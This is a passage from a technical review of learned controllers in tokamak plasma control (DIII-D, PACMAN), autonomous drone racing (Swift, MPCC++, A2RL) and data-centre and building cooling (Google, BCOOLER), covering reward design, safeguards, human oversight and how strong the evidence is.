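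A high score doesn't mean that the field is about to tear, because an island also needs a seed, a magnetic disturbance large enough to start it, and seeds occur irregularly. In one discharge the score stayed close to 1 for more than a second before the field tore. A score of 0.5 also doesn't mean a 50% chance of tearing, because the team repeated the rare unstable examples during training until they were as common as the stable ones, which probably pushes the scores up.

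The 2024 team then used this predictor as the simulator for RL. The reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } T < k \\ k - T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta_N$ is the normalised plasma pressure, $T$ is the predicted tearability and $k$ is a threshold that the designers choose before training. Suppose that $k$ is 0.5 and that a plasma has a pressure of 2.0 and a tearability of 0.45. It earns 2.0. If more heating raised these to 2.2 and 0.55, the reward would drop to −0.05. A small gain in pressure is never worth crossing the threshold, so the policy learns to stay below it first and to raise pressure second. Below the threshold, however, risk costs nothing. At equal pressure, a tearability of 0.10 and one of 0.49 earn the same reward.

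In each round of training, the program drew a set of profiles from the DIII-D archive. The policy chose the total power of the heating beams and the triangularity, which is how D-shaped the plasma's cross-section is. The predictor estimated the resulting pressure and tearability, and the program calculated the reward. Unlike the TCV team, the designers didn't need a physics simulator, because a research tokamak's archive already covers a wide variety of plasmas. But any error in the predictor also becomes an error in the training.

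### What the choice of threshold decided

Seo and colleagues trained separate policies with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and tested them on DIII-D under ITER-like conditions. They describe six discharges individually.

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Conventional, pressure target 2.3 | Tore at 2.6 s, disrupted at 3.1 s |
| Conventional, pressure target 1.7 | Stable |
| Learned, threshold 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, disrupted |
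| Learned, threshold 0.5 | Stable to the planned end |
| Learned, threshold 0.7 | Stable to the planned end, but at high predicted risk |
| Learned, with extra microwave heating | Disrupted after an unrelated loss of plasma current |

Choosing $k$ means deciding how much risk of losing the discharge is acceptable in return for higher pressure. With a threshold of 0.7, the policy pushed the pressure up harder at first, and the plasma stayed at a tearability of about 0.7 from 3.5 seconds. With a threshold of 0.5, the plasma recovered its pressure later in the discharge and achieved higher pressure over the whole period than the stable conventional discharge.

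The most cautious of the three policies failed because it couldn't reduce the beam power any further. It had kept the tearability below 0.2 until 5 seconds. The predictor could forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy called for less power, but the power was already at a minimum that people had set to stop the plasma from falling back into a state that holds heat less well. The designers hadn't included this minimum in training, so the policy relied on power reductions that the real machine didn't allow. A cautious policy reduces power often, so it was the most likely of the three to reach the limit.

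Seo and colleagues may be right that there is an optimal threshold, but they ran only one discharge at each setting, and outcomes in these plasmas depend heavily on chance. In the earlier work on the predictor, two discharges had almost identical programmed settings, yet one tore and the other stayed stable to the end. The 2024 paper argues that each discharge should count for more than a standard one because the plasma and the commands change throughout. That helps in judging whether the policy responds sensibly, but each discharge still gives only one result for whether the plasma survives.

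The results from the whole session are encouraging but hard to interpret. Before the learned controller was used, every discharge except the low-pressure one disrupted, and afterwards only two did. But in some of the earlier discharges, the field tore before the learned controller had started. The paper also reports that the policy lowered the tearability in 98.6% of unstable cases from the archive, but that figure comes from the same predictor used to train the policy.

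It is also unclear how much RL itself contributed. An earlier DIII-D controller by Fu and colleagues used a simple on-off rule for beam power and reached a similar pressure. Seo and colleagues reply that their plasma was harder to keep stable, with $q$ near the edge at 3 instead of 4. Fusion gain scales with $\beta_N/q^2$, so the same pressure at the lower $q$ gives about 1.8 times the gain. But they didn't test the simple rule on the same plasma, and it might have done nearly as well with the better predictor. They call their work a proof of concept.

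### How PACMAN turns measurements into commands

Most learned controllers for fusion have been one-off projects. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe a common framework called PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning), in which several models can use the same sensors and actuators. In every cycle it goes through these steps:

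1. PACMAN collects the latest measurements and checks them for errors, such as a temperature that isn't above zero, a reading that is too old, or a calculation of the plasma's shape that didn't converge.
2. The models run. Each one estimates what the plasma is doing or will soon do, or works out a command directly. A model doesn't run if an essential measurement has failed its check.
3. The controllers turn these results into proposed commands. A controller can be a PID loop, a set of thresholds, an MPC program or the output of an RL policy.
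4. PACMAN looks for conflicts. If two controllers send conflicting commands to an actuator, it sends no command and informs the operators.
5. It clamps the remaining commands between minimum and maximum values for heating power, gas valves, microwave mirror angles and coil currents.
6. It sends the commands to lower-level software, which has limits of its own and calculates the signals for the hardware.

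When two controllers give conflicting instructions, PACMAN's last stage applies neither, a method the team itself calls naive. SciTechDaily's September 2026 article on the project said this stage "resolves" the conflict, but the method is cruder than that word suggests. The team also acknowledges that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action. If the plasma is about to tear, it needs a change in heating, and a disagreement between two controllers could prevent any change. The team suggests a programmed shutdown as a future default. PACMAN doesn't yet hand over to a trusted backup controller, as a design with run-time assurance would.

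The clamps keep each command within a range the equipment can tolerate, but they don't keep the plasma stable. In the failed discharge with a threshold of 0.2, the plasma disrupted even though the beam power stayed within its limit.

### Five experiments on one machine

The paper reports five uses of PACMAN on DIII-D. The learned model took 0.2 to 15 milliseconds to run, although the full cycle was longer.

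| Purpose | Actuators | Model run time | Discharges reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control pressure and internal heat barriers (RL) | Beams and microwaves | 0.8 ms | One shown |
| Avoid tearing instabilities | Microwave mirrors | 0.6 ms | 11, three of them with active avoidance |
| Predict bursts from the plasma's edge | None directly | 0.2 ms | No number given |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Beams | 0.65 ms | One |
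| Control density and rotation profiles (MPC) | Beams, microwaves and gas | 15 ms | No number given |

Only the first of these uses an RL policy to control the actuators. The others combine learned models with thresholds, proportional control or MPC, so most of what the press called AI control in these experiments is a learned model supplying predictions to a fairly conventional controller.

The RL system had to make the plasma pressure follow a planned course and produce barriers inside the plasma that slow the escape of heat. One network assessed the barriers and selected one of three others, which then set the microwave power and the power of the beams aimed at the centre and away from it. PACMAN ran this process every 50 milliseconds. The networks alone decided these commands, within the hard-coded limits. The designers had trained a similar controller in a physics simulator, and the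 original version was meant for DEMO, a planned demonstration power plant. The paper shows that the system ran on a real machine, but it doesn't compare the result with a conventional controller's.

The evidence is better for the tearing controller. Farre-Kaga and colleagues trained its predictor on 6,050 discharges, 1,476 of which had tearing modes. The predictor uses a method from medical statistics that estimates how long patients will survive, with the start of a tearing mode in place of death. It outputs the probability of tearing within a period the user chooses. DIII-D has six gyrotrons, the devices that supply the microwaves. In the paper's example, when the probability rises above 10%, the first gyrotron switches from its normal task to driving current at the $q = 2$ surface. A second follows at 20%, and so on. Rothstein, Seo and colleagues explain in *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance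 with Machine Learning Controllers* that this lets the gyrotrons divide their power between preventing the instability and maintaining the plasma the experiment requires.

Press reports said the model predicted a tearing mode about 200 milliseconds ahead. Farre-Kaga and colleagues say that redirecting the microwaves and changing the plasma takes roughly that long. In the uncontrolled reference discharge, the warning came about 400 milliseconds ahead, and for most of the tearing modes the model detected in the archive, it came more than 500 milliseconds ahead. The margin for acting therefore looks larger than the press figure suggests, at least for the kinds of tearing mode the model detects.

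The team counts its predictions as correct in nine of the 11 discharges. Both failures came at a lower plasma current, where the tearing was triggered by other instabilities that the model's inputs didn't show. In three discharges under the same unstable conditions as the reference, the controller moved the microwaves and the field didn't tear. Three successes are still few, but the comparison is cleaner than the one in 2024 because all actuators except the microwave aim stayed fixed.

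### Setting goals before a discharge that lasts seconds

Physicists choose the targets and controllers before a discharge. The software acts within those choices during the discharge, and the physicists then examine the data and adjust the controllers for the next run. The fixed limits override both the learned models and the physicists. The PACMAN paper compares its software layers to a control room, in which a physics operator may tell an experimenter that a requested plasma is out of reach. People also choose the limits, which *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes as "user-set".

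SciTechDaily quotes Andy Rothstein, one of PACMAN's lead developers, as saying that a focused operator responds "on the order of seconds", while the framework typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds. In two seconds, PACMAN would run about 100 times. This comparison is an estimate, not a measurement, but it is hard to dispute that an operator would be too slow, since the conventional discharge in 2024 went from tearing to disruption in half a second. As on TCV, though, the software replaced older automation rather than people.

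Hiro Farre Kaga, the other lead developer, says that "in the end it's a human operator that sets the parameters". How much control this gives the operator depends on where the designers put the parameters. In the 2024 controller, the acceptable risk was part of the reward, so changing it meant training another policy. In the PACMAN tearing controller, the 10% and 20% thresholds sit outside the network, and a physicist can change them before the next discharge without retraining. The wave controller also lets the user set the target and the strength of its response. None of these designs lets a person reconsider the goal halfway through a discharge when the plasma does something unexpected.

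Much of the human oversight therefore happens in the review between discharges, which requires physicists to understand why the software acted. Farre-Kaga and colleagues used Shapley analysis, which divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it, and found that core temperature and rotation mattered most for stability in their experiment. For clearer results, they applied it to a second model trained only on the profiles, rather than to the model that had steered the microwaves. The analysis can suggest what to change next, but it doesn't directly show why the controller acted.

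This way of working suits a research machine, where a badly chosen goal usually wastes one short discharge. Under ITER's baseline plan, discharges would last more than 300 seconds, which would give operators time to notice a poor target and change it. They would still not have time to stop a tearing instability themselves, and they would have much less freedom to learn from failures, because a few disruptions could damage the machine.

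## Why a learned controller beat optimal control in drone racing

Few of the fusion experiments compared a learned controller with a strong conventional one. Drone-racing researchers have made that comparison and investigated what caused the difference. In drone racing, quadcopters (aircraft with four propellers) fly through square gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. Human pilots wear headsets that show the view from the drone's camera. Top speeds reach about 100 km/h, and a small error usually ends in a crash.

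### Planning the fastest lap and then following it

The conventional approach has two stages. Before the flight, a planner uses a mathematical model of the drone to calculate the fastest possible trajectory, which gives the drone's position, speed and angle at every instant. This takes hours if the model includes the drone's full physics. During the flight, MPC chooses commands that keep the drone close to the trajectory. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, write the cost that MPC minimises as

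$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{N} \lVert x_k - x_{\mathrm{ref},k}\rVert_Q + \lVert u_k - u_{\mathrm{ref},k}\rVert_R$$

where $x_k$ is the predicted state of the drone $k$ steps ahead, $u_k$ is the command, and "ref" marks the planned values. The matrices $Q$ and $R$ set how much each kind of deviation counts. Lap time doesn't appear in the formula, because the planner has already dealt with it.

A time-optimal plan uses all the available motor power throughout the lap, which leaves none for corrections. If a weak battery puts a drone flying at 20 metres per second a tenth of a second behind the plan, its planned position is 2 metres ahead. With the motors at full power, the drone can't catch up along the planned route, and a controller that only reduces the gap may cut a corner and hit a gate.

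Contouring control avoids part of this problem by following a path without a timetable. Its objective rewards progress along the path and penalises distance from it, so a late drone doesn't have to catch up. But the path still comes from a planner, which uses an even simpler model of the drone, and an expert has to tune the balance between speed and accuracy by hand at the track.

Song and colleagues used RL to train a policy that has no planned route at all. Its reward at each step was

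$$r(k) = \lVert g_k - p_{k-1}\rVert - \lVert g_k - p_k\rVert - 0.01\,\lVert \omega_k\rVert$$

where $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and $\omega_k$ is its rate of rotation. A drone flying straight at a gate at 20 metres per second gets 0.2 metres closer in a hundredth of a second, so it earns 0.2, less a small penalty for any rotation. A collision costs 10, and finishing earns 10.

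The reward is still a substitute for lap time, although Song and colleagues describe this approach as optimising the task directly. Lap time is a single number available only at the end of a lap, which makes it hard to tell which commands helped. The progress terms between two gates add up to the distance gained, however long the drone takes, so the incentive to fly fast comes from the discount factor, which gives more weight to earlier gains.

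### Separating the optimiser from the objective

Song and colleagues compared the learned policy with both conventional methods on a seven-gate track designed by a professional pilot. All three methods used the same simple model of the drone for planning or training. The team tested them in a simulator based on that model, in one with more realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone. In the simulators, each method flew from 50 random starting positions. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights.

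| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The learned policy was the slowest of the three in the simple simulator, but it always finished. The conventional methods can also be reliable if engineers make them slower. In earlier work on the same track, trajectory tracking succeeded in every flight when the planned trajectory used less thrust than the motors could deliver, and its lap time was 6.12 seconds. A cautiously tuned contouring controller averaged 5.8 seconds. The policy's lap time of 5.35 seconds is about 13% and 8% shorter than these, respectively, which is probably a fairer measure of its advantage than the crash rates in the table.

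RL could have won because it finds better solutions to a given objective, or because it can optimise a better objective. To test the first explanation, Song and colleagues trained a policy to minimise the same tracking cost as MPC. MPC followed the trajectory more closely. Both flew the track in about 4.9 seconds in the simple simulator and failed in the realistic one, so RL was not the better optimiser.

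They tested the second explanation by using RL to train two policies, one with the tracking cost and one with the gate-progress reward. They didn't randomise the simulator's parameters for either. Both policies did well in the simple simulator. In the realistic one, the tracking policy failed, while the gate-progress policy passed every gate and kept its lap times low. It also flew closer to the centres of the gates, probably because a drone that passes 30 cm off-centre misses the reward for closing the last 30 cm.

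The team also compared how the two objectives value positions in front of a gate. The tracking cost rates the planned position for that instant as best, even if the drone can no longer get there safely. Gate progress gives a high value to any position from which the drone can fly on through the gate, and a low value to positions near the gate's edge. After a disturbance, the gate-progress policy can therefore take a new route, while the tracking controller steers back towards the planned route, which may no longer be the best.

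Song and colleagues conclude that RL's advantage is "not that it optimizes its objective better but that it optimizes a better objective". Their experiments support this for trajectory tracking, the more fragile of the two conventional methods, but are less conclusive for contouring control, which already rewards progress. The team didn't test MPC with the gate-progress reward because they consider it unsuitable for classical optimal control, which generally needs smooth objectives with a simpler form.

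### What a stronger MPC recovered

Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024), in *MPCC++*, tested how much better contouring control could become. Two of them, Angel Romero and Davide Scaramuzza, had also worked on the 2023 comparison. They made three changes:

- They turned the gates into a constraint. The older controller raised the penalty for leaving the path near each gate, so it could still trade a higher risk of collision for speed. The new one has to keep the drone inside a virtual tunnel that is wide between gates and narrows to fit through each opening.
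- They corrected the model of the drone with a term learned from real flights, which covers aerodynamic effects and thrust that the basic physics leaves out.
- They replaced hand-tuning with a program that tries different controller settings and scores them by lap time.

The improved controller's lap times were similar to those of the best RL policy. It hit no gates in simulation or on the real drone, at speeds above 80 km/h. Much of the gap that Song and colleagues found could therefore be closed without RL. The controller still uses a planned centreline, so dividing the task into planning and control doesn't by itself make a drone slow.

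The result still supports part of the 2023 conclusion, though it contradicts the claim that only RL can make use of a good objective. The tunnel lets the drone leave the centreline where there is room, and tuning by lap time brings the controller's objective closer to the real one. Both changes improved the objective, as RL had done. The better model addresses a different weakness, which suggests that some of RL's advantage in 2023 came from the poor model the conventional methods had to rely on during flight.

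Zhao, Schlüter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC*, let MPC learn from its own laps. Their controller stores the states the drone passed through on successful laps. Because the drone has already finished from those states, the controller can plan a short, faster stretch that ends near one of them. On a real drone, this cut lap time by 6.05% compared with the most aggressively tuned version of MPCC++. MPCC++ is also a model-based controller, so the result doesn't show that the method would beat a learned policy. But Zhao and colleagues say that MPCC++ and its predecessor match RL's lap times more consistently in repeated real flights, and that learned policies often need retraining for a new track.

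### Swift's races against three champions

Song and colleagues also raced their policy against three professional pilots in June 2022, and it beat all of them. But 36 motion-capture cameras around the arena measured the drone's position almost perfectly, while the pilots had only video. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that used only the drone's onboard sensors and computer to race the same three pilots.

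In Swift, a conventional estimator calculates the drone's motion from camera images and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. A separate neural network finds the corners of the gates in the images, and a Kalman filter uses them to correct the estimate. The policy receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the positions of the next gate's four corners, and four for the policy's previous command. It outputs a total thrust and three rates of rotation, the same commands a human pilot gives. A PID controller turns these into motor signals, so RL replaced the planner and the tracking controller but not this lowest-level control loop.

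The reward had four parts. The policy gained reward for progress towards the next gate and for keeping the camera pointed at it. It lost reward for fast rotation and abrupt commands, and for hitting a gate or leaving the permitted space. The designers rewarded pointing the camera, which isn't a goal of racing, because seeing the gate improves the position estimate. They therefore still had to put their knowledge of the drone into the objective.

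The first round of training took 50 minutes on one workstation, but a policy trained only in the original simulator performed poorly on the real drone. The team therefore corrected the simulator with flight data:

1. An early policy flew the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, with motion capture supplying its position.
2. The team compared Swift's own position estimates with the true positions, and the drone's real accelerations with the simulated ones.
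3. They added both kinds of error to the simulator. The estimation errors looked random, so the simulator drew a new pattern of drift each time. The acceleration errors were mostly repeatable, so the simulator looked up similar moments from the real flights.
4. They trained the policy further in the corrected simulator, for a fifth as many steps as before.

Tests in simulation suggest this correction was essential. Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with an RL policy trained under ideal conditions, another trained with randomised parameters, and MPC tracking a time-optimal trajectory. None of the three could complete a lap once the simulator included realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates. This weakens the case that the choice of objective explains RL's success, because the gate-progress policy in Song and colleagues' study had worked under realistic aerodynamics without this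 correction. The two studies used different drones and training set-ups, which may explain the different results, but a good objective doesn't guarantee a robust policy.

The human pilots were Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper, all international or national champions. They had a week to practise on the track, and their drones matched Swift's in weight, shape and propulsion. Swift won five of nine races against Vanover, four of seven against Bitmatta and six of nine against Schaepper. Its best time was half a second faster than the best human time. Swift's advantages besides its flying included a shorter delay between sensing and acting, 40 milliseconds compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, although the pilots' cameras delivered images four times as often.

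Swift lost ten races. It collided with the opponent in four, hit a gate in another four, and was slower in two. Its reward didn't account for an opponent, and the policy had no information about one, so it flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind. Human pilots with a clear lead could slow down to reduce the risk of crashing. They could also continue after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do.

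### The Abu Dhabi races of 2025 and 2026

Swift's designers raced on a track where they had already collected motion-capture data. In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League organised a more independent test. They supplied the drones, chose the hall and track, and didn't let teams measure the track precisely. They allowed only one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, with no external positioning system. Teams did receive maps of the track in advance, according to *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page by MRS, one of the competing groups.

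A team from Delft University of Technology won both the time trial and the knockout tournament against human pilots. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes the team's system, which uses a map of the gates to work out where the drone is. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* wrongly reports that the drone had no preloaded map. The policy is a small network that commands the four motors directly, 500 times a second, so it also replaces the PID loop that Swift had kept. The drone's best time for two laps through 11 gates was 16.56 seconds.

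The drone eliminated three human world champions, one in each round. It finished in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, and neither opponent recorded a time. The official results list no times for the final. For comparison, the winner of the all-human semi-final that day took 20.74 seconds, and the pilots in the runner-up race took 19.14 and 19.71. The drone was clearly faster, but one race against each opponent is little evidence of how often it would win.

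Another entry in the time trial, described in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), used separate planning and control and reached 43.2 km/h, compared with about 100 km/h for the Delft drone. The two systems also estimated position differently, so the speed difference can't be attributed to RL alone. Delft's own results depended heavily on position estimation. The winning time-trial policy crashed in two of four flights because hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit. The team then changed the estimator to use accelerations predicted by a physics model whenever the limit was exceeded, and the next three flights succeeded.

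A human pilot, MinChan Kim, won the next championship in January 2026. He narrowly beat TII Racing's autonomous drone in a best-of-nine final, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers. TII Racing had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event. An Arabic-language report, Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*, says the score was 4–4 before the drone hit a gate in the last race and couldn't recover. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said that Kim could recover from a crash and their drone couldn't. Swift also had this weakness in 2022, and it remained even though the drones had become faster.

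### Human choices before the lap

Nobody steers or supervises an autonomous racing drone during a lap. At its top speed of 28 metres per second, the Delft drone would travel another 6 metres before an expert pilot could react. People therefore influence the flight only through the drone's design and the changes they make between flights.

The Delft team trained several policies with different balances of speed and reliability. The most reliable took about 23 seconds for the two laps and succeeded in 88.4% of its 43 flights. The designers had capped the progress reward for this policy and the next slowest at 10 metres per second, so flying faster earned no extra reward. The team flew the fastest policy against the human pilots in the semi-final and final. Choosing a policy determined how much risk the team accepted, much as choosing the threshold did in the tearing experiments on DIII-D, but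 the racing team could switch policies during the event.

The researchers also had to correct the reward after an early policy overheated the motors by switching them almost entirely between minimum and maximum power. The reward had not penalized heat, so they added a penalty for large, sudden changes in motor commands.

Some of these problems could only be found in real flights. Average times in simulation closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates did not predict real ones well because the simulator didn't include errors in the vision system. After a crash or repair, the camera often sat at a slightly different angle. The team would then fly the drone around the track with one of the safer policies and use the recorded images to recalibrate the camera.

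This way of working is acceptable because crashes have minor consequences. The Delft drone weighed 966 grams, and the team could repair it and fly again. Song and colleagues' reward function and those of most of the Delft policies set the penalty for a collision equal to the reward for 10 metres of progress, and the drone also lost any reward it would have collected in the rest of the flight. Designers could hardly set such a low penalty for crashing a crewed aircraft or for a disruption in ITER.

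## Cooling plants, where advice became direct control

A cooling plant changes over minutes and hours, so a person has time to read a recommendation, consider it and carry it out, which isn't possible while a drone flies a lap or a plasma becomes unstable. In 2016, Google's data-centre operators carried out the recommendations of a learned system in this way. By 2018 the company had let the system change the settings itself, after the operators complained that following its advice took too much effort.

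### What there is to decide in a cooling plant

Large buildings commonly use water to carry heat away. Chilled water absorbs heat from the indoor air and returns to the plant. There, a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, moves the heat into a second loop of water. Pumps send that water to a cooling tower outside, where fans and evaporation release the heat into the air.

Running the tower harder uses more electricity but returns colder water, so the chiller needs less power. The best balance between the two depends on the weather, the amount of heat to remove and the number of machines running. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain that most plants follow a fixed set of rules called the sequence of operations. The rules switch equipment on and off and send setpoints, such as a water temperature, to lower-level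 controllers. Engineers would need a very long time to write good rules for every combination of weather and load, so they use coarse ones. In the study's data, for example, the rules kept the setpoint for the tower's water temperature constant.

### Google's move from recommendations to control

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of neural networks predicted the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy used by the building divided by the energy used by its computers. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation wouldn't push the plant past its operating limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

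Evans and Gao report that the system cut cooling energy at a live data centre by 40% and the PUE overhead, which is the part of PUE above 1, by 15%. In a building with a hypothetical PUE of 1.20, a 15% cut in the overhead would lower PUE to 1.17 and total energy use by 2.5%. The published graph covers one typical day of testing, on which PUE dropped when the recommendations were switched on and rose again when they were switched off. This is good evidence that the system did something useful, but one day isn't enough to establish how much it would save over a year. Evans and Gao also describe the cooling reduction as "up to 40 percent" in one place and as consistently 40% in another.

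The operators learned from the advice, for instance, to spread the cooling load over more machines instead of fewer. But they told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the same savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system. Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the plant, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and sends the best permitted combination to the data centre. An operator checking each combination at that pace would have had 288 to check a day.

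Some of the work that direct control removed dated only from 2016, when the advisory system created it. Operators also gave up the ability to refuse any single action before it happened. Instead, they set limits in advance and could leave AI control if they didn't like what they saw.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

- The system estimates how confident it is in each possible action and drops those with low confidence.
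- Two layers of checks verify each action. The cloud software compares it with limits defined by the operators, and the local control system then compares it with its own.
- The system continuously monitors the plant for violations of the safety constraints.
- If the learned controller violates them, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state.
- The switch is smooth, to avoid sudden changes to the equipment.
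- The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication.
- The site's existing rules remain available as a backup.
- Operators can override the system at any time.

Confidence estimates and two-layer checks affect which action the plant carries out. Most of the other safeguards are ways to stop using the learned controller without disrupting the plant. They are practical here because the old rules can still run the building, though less efficiently. The designers also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

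The direct-control system improved efficiency by about 30% on average, measured as the reduction in kilowatts per ton, the power needed for each ton of cooling (about 3.5 kW of heat removed). A plant that went from 0.60 to 0.42 kW per ton would have improved by 30%. The 40% figure from 2016 measures something different. Gamble and Gao compared twelve-month averages with the plants' performance before AI control. The improvement was 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. They attribute the increase to the growing amount of training data.

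Averaging over a year evens out the seasons, but the equipment, the operators' habits and other conditions may have changed since the baseline period. The 40% and 30% figures have different baselines and cover different sites, so the lower figure doesn't mean that direct control worked worse than advice. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, said the system had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

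Sources disagree on whether Google's system used reinforcement learning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count it as confirmed RL without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. Neither of Google's two announcements mentions reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, however, describe their RL algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

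The two descriptions are compatible. A system can choose commands by forecasting their effects, as predictive control does, and also retrain on the results, as RL does. Google's account is consistent with this but doesn't describe the training procedure, so Rawat's caution is reasonable.

### Learning from the plant itself

Luo and colleagues published far more detail about their system, BCOOLER. They tested it with Trane at two sites: a chiller plant serving several buildings on a university campus, and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Cooling demand in such buildings changes with the number of people inside, whereas a Google data centre produces fairly steady heat. BCOOLER replaced the sequence of operations, so the tests again compared it with older automation rather than with people.

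Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 observations that its designers had selected from 176, and chose values for 12 actions. At one site the actions included the water temperature of each of three chillers, the flow of water to the tower, and the numbers of chillers, towers and pumps in use. The reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

The designers had no accurate simulator of either plant. They had less than a year of records from operation under the old rules, and these were poor training data. The rules had kept many settings constant, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the other readings and ignored the actions. Their predictions were accurate but couldn't show what would happen if a setting changed. Skogestad was right in this case that a steadily run plant doesn't produce the data machine learning needs.

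To address this, the team removed inputs that let the networks avoid learning about the actions. They also wrote a few dozen tests based on what cooling experts knew, for example that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. The tests checked whether each new model's predictions changed in the right direction, and the combined test results became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

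Finally, the team discarded the old records and trained only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control. This left about a tenth as much data, but the settings varied much more. Recording every five minutes, a plant produces only about 300 records a day, or roughly 10,000 a month. The team retrained the networks every day on all the data so far. The facility managers expected BCOOLER to match the old rules within a few weeks.

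### Choosing one setting out of 100,000

BCOOLER has no policy network like those in the fusion and drone projects. It searches through possible actions instead, which makes it easier to enforce a long list of constraints. At each step it does the following:

1. It generates about 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which satisfy the constraints on actions. Most are close to the present settings, so that the plant can make fine adjustments, but a few are further away.
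2. Ten neural networks with the same structure predict what each combination would do over the next 15 minutes. They predict the average power use and the highest or lowest value of every sensor reading that has a limit. The networks started training from different random weights, so their disagreement gives an estimate of uncertainty.
3. BCOOLER discards every combination that might break a limit on a sensor reading. For an upper limit $u$, it keeps a combination only if $\mu_c + \sigma_c \le u$, where $\mu_c$ is the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma_c$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far apart they are.
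4. In 95% of steps, it chooses the remaining combination with the lowest $\mu_E + \sigma_E$, the predicted power plus its uncertainty. In the other 5%, it explores by choosing at random, giving better odds to combinations with a low $\mu_E - \sigma_E$.

Suppose only three combinations are left after the first step, and the chilled water must not exceed 45 °F (about 7 °C). These numbers are invented.

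| Combination | Predicted power | Predicted highest water temperature | Power plus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 10 kW | 44.0 ± 0.4 °F | 510 kW |
| B | 470 ± 60 kW | 43.8 ± 0.5 °F | 530 kW |
| C | 460 ± 10 kW | 44.8 ± 0.5 °F | Discarded |

C has the lowest predicted power use, and its average prediction of 44.8 is within the limit, but adding 0.5 gives 45.3, which is over it. BCOOLER therefore discards C, whether or not it is exploring. B is predicted to use less power than A, but the networks' predictions for it vary so much that its score is worse, so BCOOLER normally chooses A. When BCOOLER explores, it subtracts the uncertainty, which gives B a score of 410 and A a score of 490 and makes B the more likely choice. If B does use only 470 kW, that record makes the networks' predictions for similar settings more certain, and BCOOLER can then choose those settings in normal operation.

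The safety margin is modest. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with the same spread, a combination that only just passed would break the limit about one time in six. Comparing the networks also can't reveal a problem that all ten fail to predict, such as a fault that never appeared in the data.

The designers kept some decisions out of the learned part. A chiller mustn't switch on and off more than once every two hours, so deciding whether to switch one off requires looking two hours ahead, but the networks predict only 15 minutes ahead. The designers therefore wrote rules for the number of chillers, based on expert advice and past data, and left the remaining settings to the search. They didn't automate the order in which the chillers take turns, because its effects occur over weeks.

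### Trials on alternating days

For about three months at each site, control of the plant alternated daily between BCOOLER and the sequence of operations. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each change so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's result. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and heat loads. This is a much stronger design than Google's comparison with past performance, since both controllers ran the same equipment in the same season.

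BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat attributes the 9% saving to the university, based on the order in which the paper introduces the sites. Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant because they had improved the old rules while preparing the sites for the trial.

Savings over a whole year could also be lower than in the trials. The trials took place as the weather was changing between warm and cool, and BCOOLER saved more when it was cool and the load was low. On hot days with high loads, when a plant uses the most energy, the machines run near full capacity and the controller has fewer choices. The measured savings grew over time, but Luo and colleagues can't tell how much of this came from better models, software fixes during the trials or cooler autumn weather.

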